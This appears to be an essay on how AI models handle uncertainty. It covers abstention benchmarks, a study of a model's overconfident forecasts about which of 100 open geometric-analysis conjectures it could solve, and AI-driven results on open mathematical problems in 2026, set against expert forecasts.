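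An agent can acquire evidence, transform it into a more useful form, or probe, which means changing something to see what happens. Transforming evidence is a kind of computation because, like redrawing a diagram, it adds no information. Acquiring and probing address empirical uncertainty. An agent can use the usual value-of-information rule to choose among its available actions, but not to find one that its designers left out.

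The paper reports no experiments but proposes a good one, in which an agent faces the same task with different epistemic actions available. In one condition the experimenter tells the agent which action to take, and in another the agent has to choose it unprompted. If the agent succeeds only when told, it can use evidence but can't recognise that it needs any.

### Abstaining for the wrong reason

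A model can also abstain correctly without understanding why a question can't be answered, because many unanswerable questions look odd. Fan and colleagues made one set by attaching questions to the wrong stories, so that a paragraph about Paco's cookies is followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has. They made another by removing a necessary premise from competition problems, where a model has to do real mathematics to find what is missing.

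| Model | Wrong question attached | Number deleted, grade school | Premise deleted, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

The questions in all three sets are equally unanswerable, but abstention drops sharply as the wording makes this less obvious. Some of AbstentionBench's mathematics and science questions are probably recognisable as unanswerable too, since Kirichenko and colleagues made them by deleting everything before the final question. Even the box puzzles may contain a cue. In the examples that Mazzaccara and colleagues print, the answerable version rules out two boxes and the unanswerable version rules out one, so a model could get both right by counting the negatives.

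Asking a model for its reason helps to rule out that it abstained only because the phrasing was strange. In Liu and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B abstained on 54.2% of the altered contest problems and gave the right reason on 48.2%, so strange phrasing alone doesn't explain most of its abstentions.

The opposite worry is that a model abstains because a question is hard. We can compare how often three imaginary models would abstain on four kinds of question.

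| Model's rule | Easy, solvable | Hard, solvable | Gap easy to spot | Gap hard to spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if the wording looks odd | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Abstain if no answer turns up | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstain if the information leaves the answer open | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

All three get a perfect score on a test with only easy solvable questions and obvious gaps. Only hard solvable questions separate a model that identifies the gap from one that gives up when it gets stuck.

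Few studies include hard, solvable problems in a way that would show whether models abstain because a problem can't be solved or because it is hard. The models Fan and colleagues tested almost never abstained on the complete grade-school problems, but those are easy. On the competition problems, Gemma-2-27B seemed to do best, abstaining on 38.5% of the altered versions, but it also abstained on 11.5% of the complete ones. Gu and colleagues tested two models on 450 hard, solvable olympiad problems after standard reinforcement learning, and the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose slightly for both. The training therefore didn't harm their mathematics, but they may have started to abstain on problems they would have failed anyway. The test can't detect this because a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both count as unsolved. Gu and colleagues also didn't report this test for Judge-Then-Solve,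 the method that made the models most willing to abstain.

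## What attempts on open mathematical problems show

Open mathematical problems are a good source of hard but solvable questions, which the abstention tests rarely include. Doubt about a conjecture is logical uncertainty, because no measurement of the world would settle it. No answer key exists for a model to have memorised, but a computer can check a proof once somebody finds one. AI companies and mathematicians also used a lot of computing on these problems in 2026, so we can see what it achieved. The main complication is that a conjecture may be impossible to prove or disprove from the accepted axioms, in which case a search for a proof will never end.

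### A forecast for each of 100 conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes. For each one, the model had to estimate at least a 50% chance of settling it in one or two focused sessions. Half were supposed to be little known and half moderately well known.

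The model made its forecasts on August 12, 2026 and worked on the conjectures until September 1, using web search, numerical and symbolic computation, and parallel copies of itself. Another copy of the model checked each claimed solution. The accepted proofs also have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, although some assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain.

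Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that had solutions by August 12 and five with faulty statements. One faulty statement allowed a parameter to be zero, which made its equation impose no condition. The model disproved that version but not the intended conjecture.

On the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, which amounts to about 54 expected solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

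| Forecast | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate and said 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored 0.093.

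The order of the forecasts was more useful than the percentages, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician choosing where to start could reasonably begin with the highest-rated conjectures and ignore the percentages.

But there were only nine successes. If the ratings had been unrelated to success, at least four of the nine would have landed in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The successes also weren't independent, since one argument solved two related conjectures and another solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

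They also did not fix the amount of work per conjecture. If the model worked harder on the conjectures it had rated highly, its ratings would look informative even if they were arbitrary.

Letting the model pick the conjectures doesn't explain its overconfidence, because a forecaster whose 60% claims come true 60% of the time stays calibrated when it selects questions by its own forecasts. But the request may have inflated the numbers. A model that has to find 100 conjectures with at least even odds may rate an unlikely one at 50% to complete the list, and almost half of the 87 forecasts were in the fifties. The selection also means we don't know how accurate the model's forecasts would be for problems it rated at 5% or 20%.

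### Mistaking a reduction for a proof

Khaitan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence mainly to the model repeatedly mistaking a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction shows that a conjecture would follow from some simpler claim, which still needs its own proof.

The conjecture with the 90% forecast concerned the index of a particular surface, which is the number of independent ways to deform it that reduce its area. The model reduced the conjecture to a family of inequalities but couldn't prove them. It had given 85% to a similar conjecture that another surface has an index of four. It reduced this conjecture to the signs of two explicit quantities, and Lean confirmed the reduction, but the model did not prove the signs. In other cases, the model had numerical evidence that some quantity stayed positive, but the quantity approached zero as the parameters approached extreme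 values.

We would expect these mistakes from a reasoner that judges a problem by how promising its first steps look. A reduction can remove most of the apparent work but leave nearly all of the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues' warning about heuristic estimates also applies, because the model's forecasts didn't allow enough for what it would discover as it worked.

The model's judgments of its finished work seem to have been much better than its forecasts. For the 75 conjectures that are still open, its records listed only partial progress and the smallest remaining obstacle. A copy of the model can check a finished argument line by line, but a forecast has to cover steps that nobody has written yet.

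### When a search would have been enough

Five of the conjectures the model listed as open already had published solutions. It gave itself a 65% chance of settling one of them, which concerns surfaces that keep their shape as they move between two close planes. As with the question about Messi's club, the sensible next step was to look up the answer. Even in pure mathematics, a reasoner can waste computing on a problem that has already been solved.

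Mathematicians also mistake solved problems for open ones. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website tracking Paul Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. Khaitan and colleagues didn't run uniform literature searches, so they haven't ruled out earlier solutions to some of the nine problems the model solved.

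### How little a failure reveals

The model failed on 78 conjectures. Solutions to three of them appeared elsewhere after it had made its forecasts, so its failure on those three clearly didn't mean they were beyond proof. For the other 75, nobody knows whether the model needed more computing, a better idea or stronger axioms.

A single failure is weak evidence that the axioms don't settle a conjecture, because the model fails so often. Suppose the axioms settle 95% of such conjectures, and the model solves a tenth of those. Out of 1,000 conjectures, it would fail on 905, of which the axioms settle 855. So a failure would lower the chance that the axioms settle a conjecture from 95% to only about 94.5%.

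The study doesn't provide a performance profile either, because Khaitan and colleagues don't report the tokens or number of attempts for each conjecture. They also note that the model's original list was based on several weeks of work rather than one or two sessions. Its forecasts were capability forecasts for an uncertain amount of effort, so we can't use them to estimate how much another week would have gained.

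### The record of 2026

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

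Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. More than 90% of the attempts produced nothing, so if the failed attempts took just as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for each problem on which it got a result. That would still be little compute for questions that had been open for decades.

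The success rate is close to the 10.3% in Khaitan and colleagues' study, probably by coincidence, since the models and problems were different. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Rates like these depend on which problems someone chooses to count. OpenAI also released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the model predicted which attempts would fail.

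An unfinished result can wrongly suggest that AI is stuck. The Riemann hypothesis (RH), which governs how evenly the primes are spread, is the claim that certain zeros of a function all have a coordinate, called the real part, equal to 1/2. The October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving "without also getting RH". Within seven weeks, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the whole hypothesis by the company's internal models.

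The Riemann hypothesis was one of many open problems attempted with AI. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

When one of these problems was settled by a proof or a counterexample, the answer had followed from the axioms all along. Mathematicians' ignorance of it was compute-limited, in the broad sense that includes not having thought of the right argument. This is strong evidence that much of what looked like a permanent gap in knowledge was unfinished thinking. But mathematicians could tell this only after they had settled the problems, and the results don't show which of the problems still open are also compute-limited.

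The record also doesn't generalize to all questions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) observes that anyone can make up open problems, such as finding the digit of π in position 10 to the power 10^10. Most aren't worth attention, and some are so easy or so hard for known techniques that working on them would teach nobody anything. Mathematicians keep discussing a problem partly because progress on it seems possible, so the problems they discuss most are already a selected group.

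### Experts on P versus NP

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The complexity theorists Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow both believe the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but they disagree about whether a proof is near.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports only small changes in confidence that P ≠ NP. It fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim about how long some NP problems take to solve. It rose to 96% after Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on November 23. Aaronson had no idea whether to expect a proof of P ≠ NP itself in a day or a year.

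A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson felt "for the first time ever, that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". A result about multiplying large tables of numbers had changed his view. Multiplying two n × n tables takes about n^ω steps, and the smallest possible ω had been unknown since the 1960s. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2, and he had never expected proving that it is above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

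Fortnow expects a much longer wait. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December 3 post on the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow argues that the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

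Aaronson and Fortnow assign similar probabilities to "P ≠ NP" but very different ones to "the search for a proof will stop soon". They have the same published evidence, so neither could persuade the other just by pointing to a missing fact. When the search will stop depends largely on whether AI can invent techniques or only combine old ones.

The evidence on that is mixed. Leech and colleagues report that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Aaronson notes that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with diagonalization, an old technique that Turing's argument also uses. But Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, gives an example that counts against Fortnow. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have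 the same colour. People had raised the lower limit to five by finding a finite set of points that can't be coloured this way with only four colours. OpenAI's model raised it to six with an entirely different approach, building on an idea that others had used for a narrower version of the problem. Gasarch had assumed that OpenAI got there by searching for a bigger set of points.

Experts' recent forecasts give little reason to trust either view. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls three guesses about when the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions, would be proved. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, which was too early. In 2016 Gasarch guessed 2026, which was right. In January 2026 Gasarch predicted another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came seven months later. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved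 the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner guest who asked whether that proof was still several years away, and the news arrived the next morning.

These experts underestimated AI and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra overestimated its own chances, but the two errors are compatible. The model's forecast was about its own success within weeks, while the experts were predicting what a whole field would do with models that didn't exist yet. The experts' error gives some reason to lean towards Aaronson on P versus NP, but not much, since methods that solved related problems can all fail on another. If decades pass without a proof, Fortnow's forecast will have been right, and mathematicians still won't know whether they lack a technique or whether the axioms can't settle the question.
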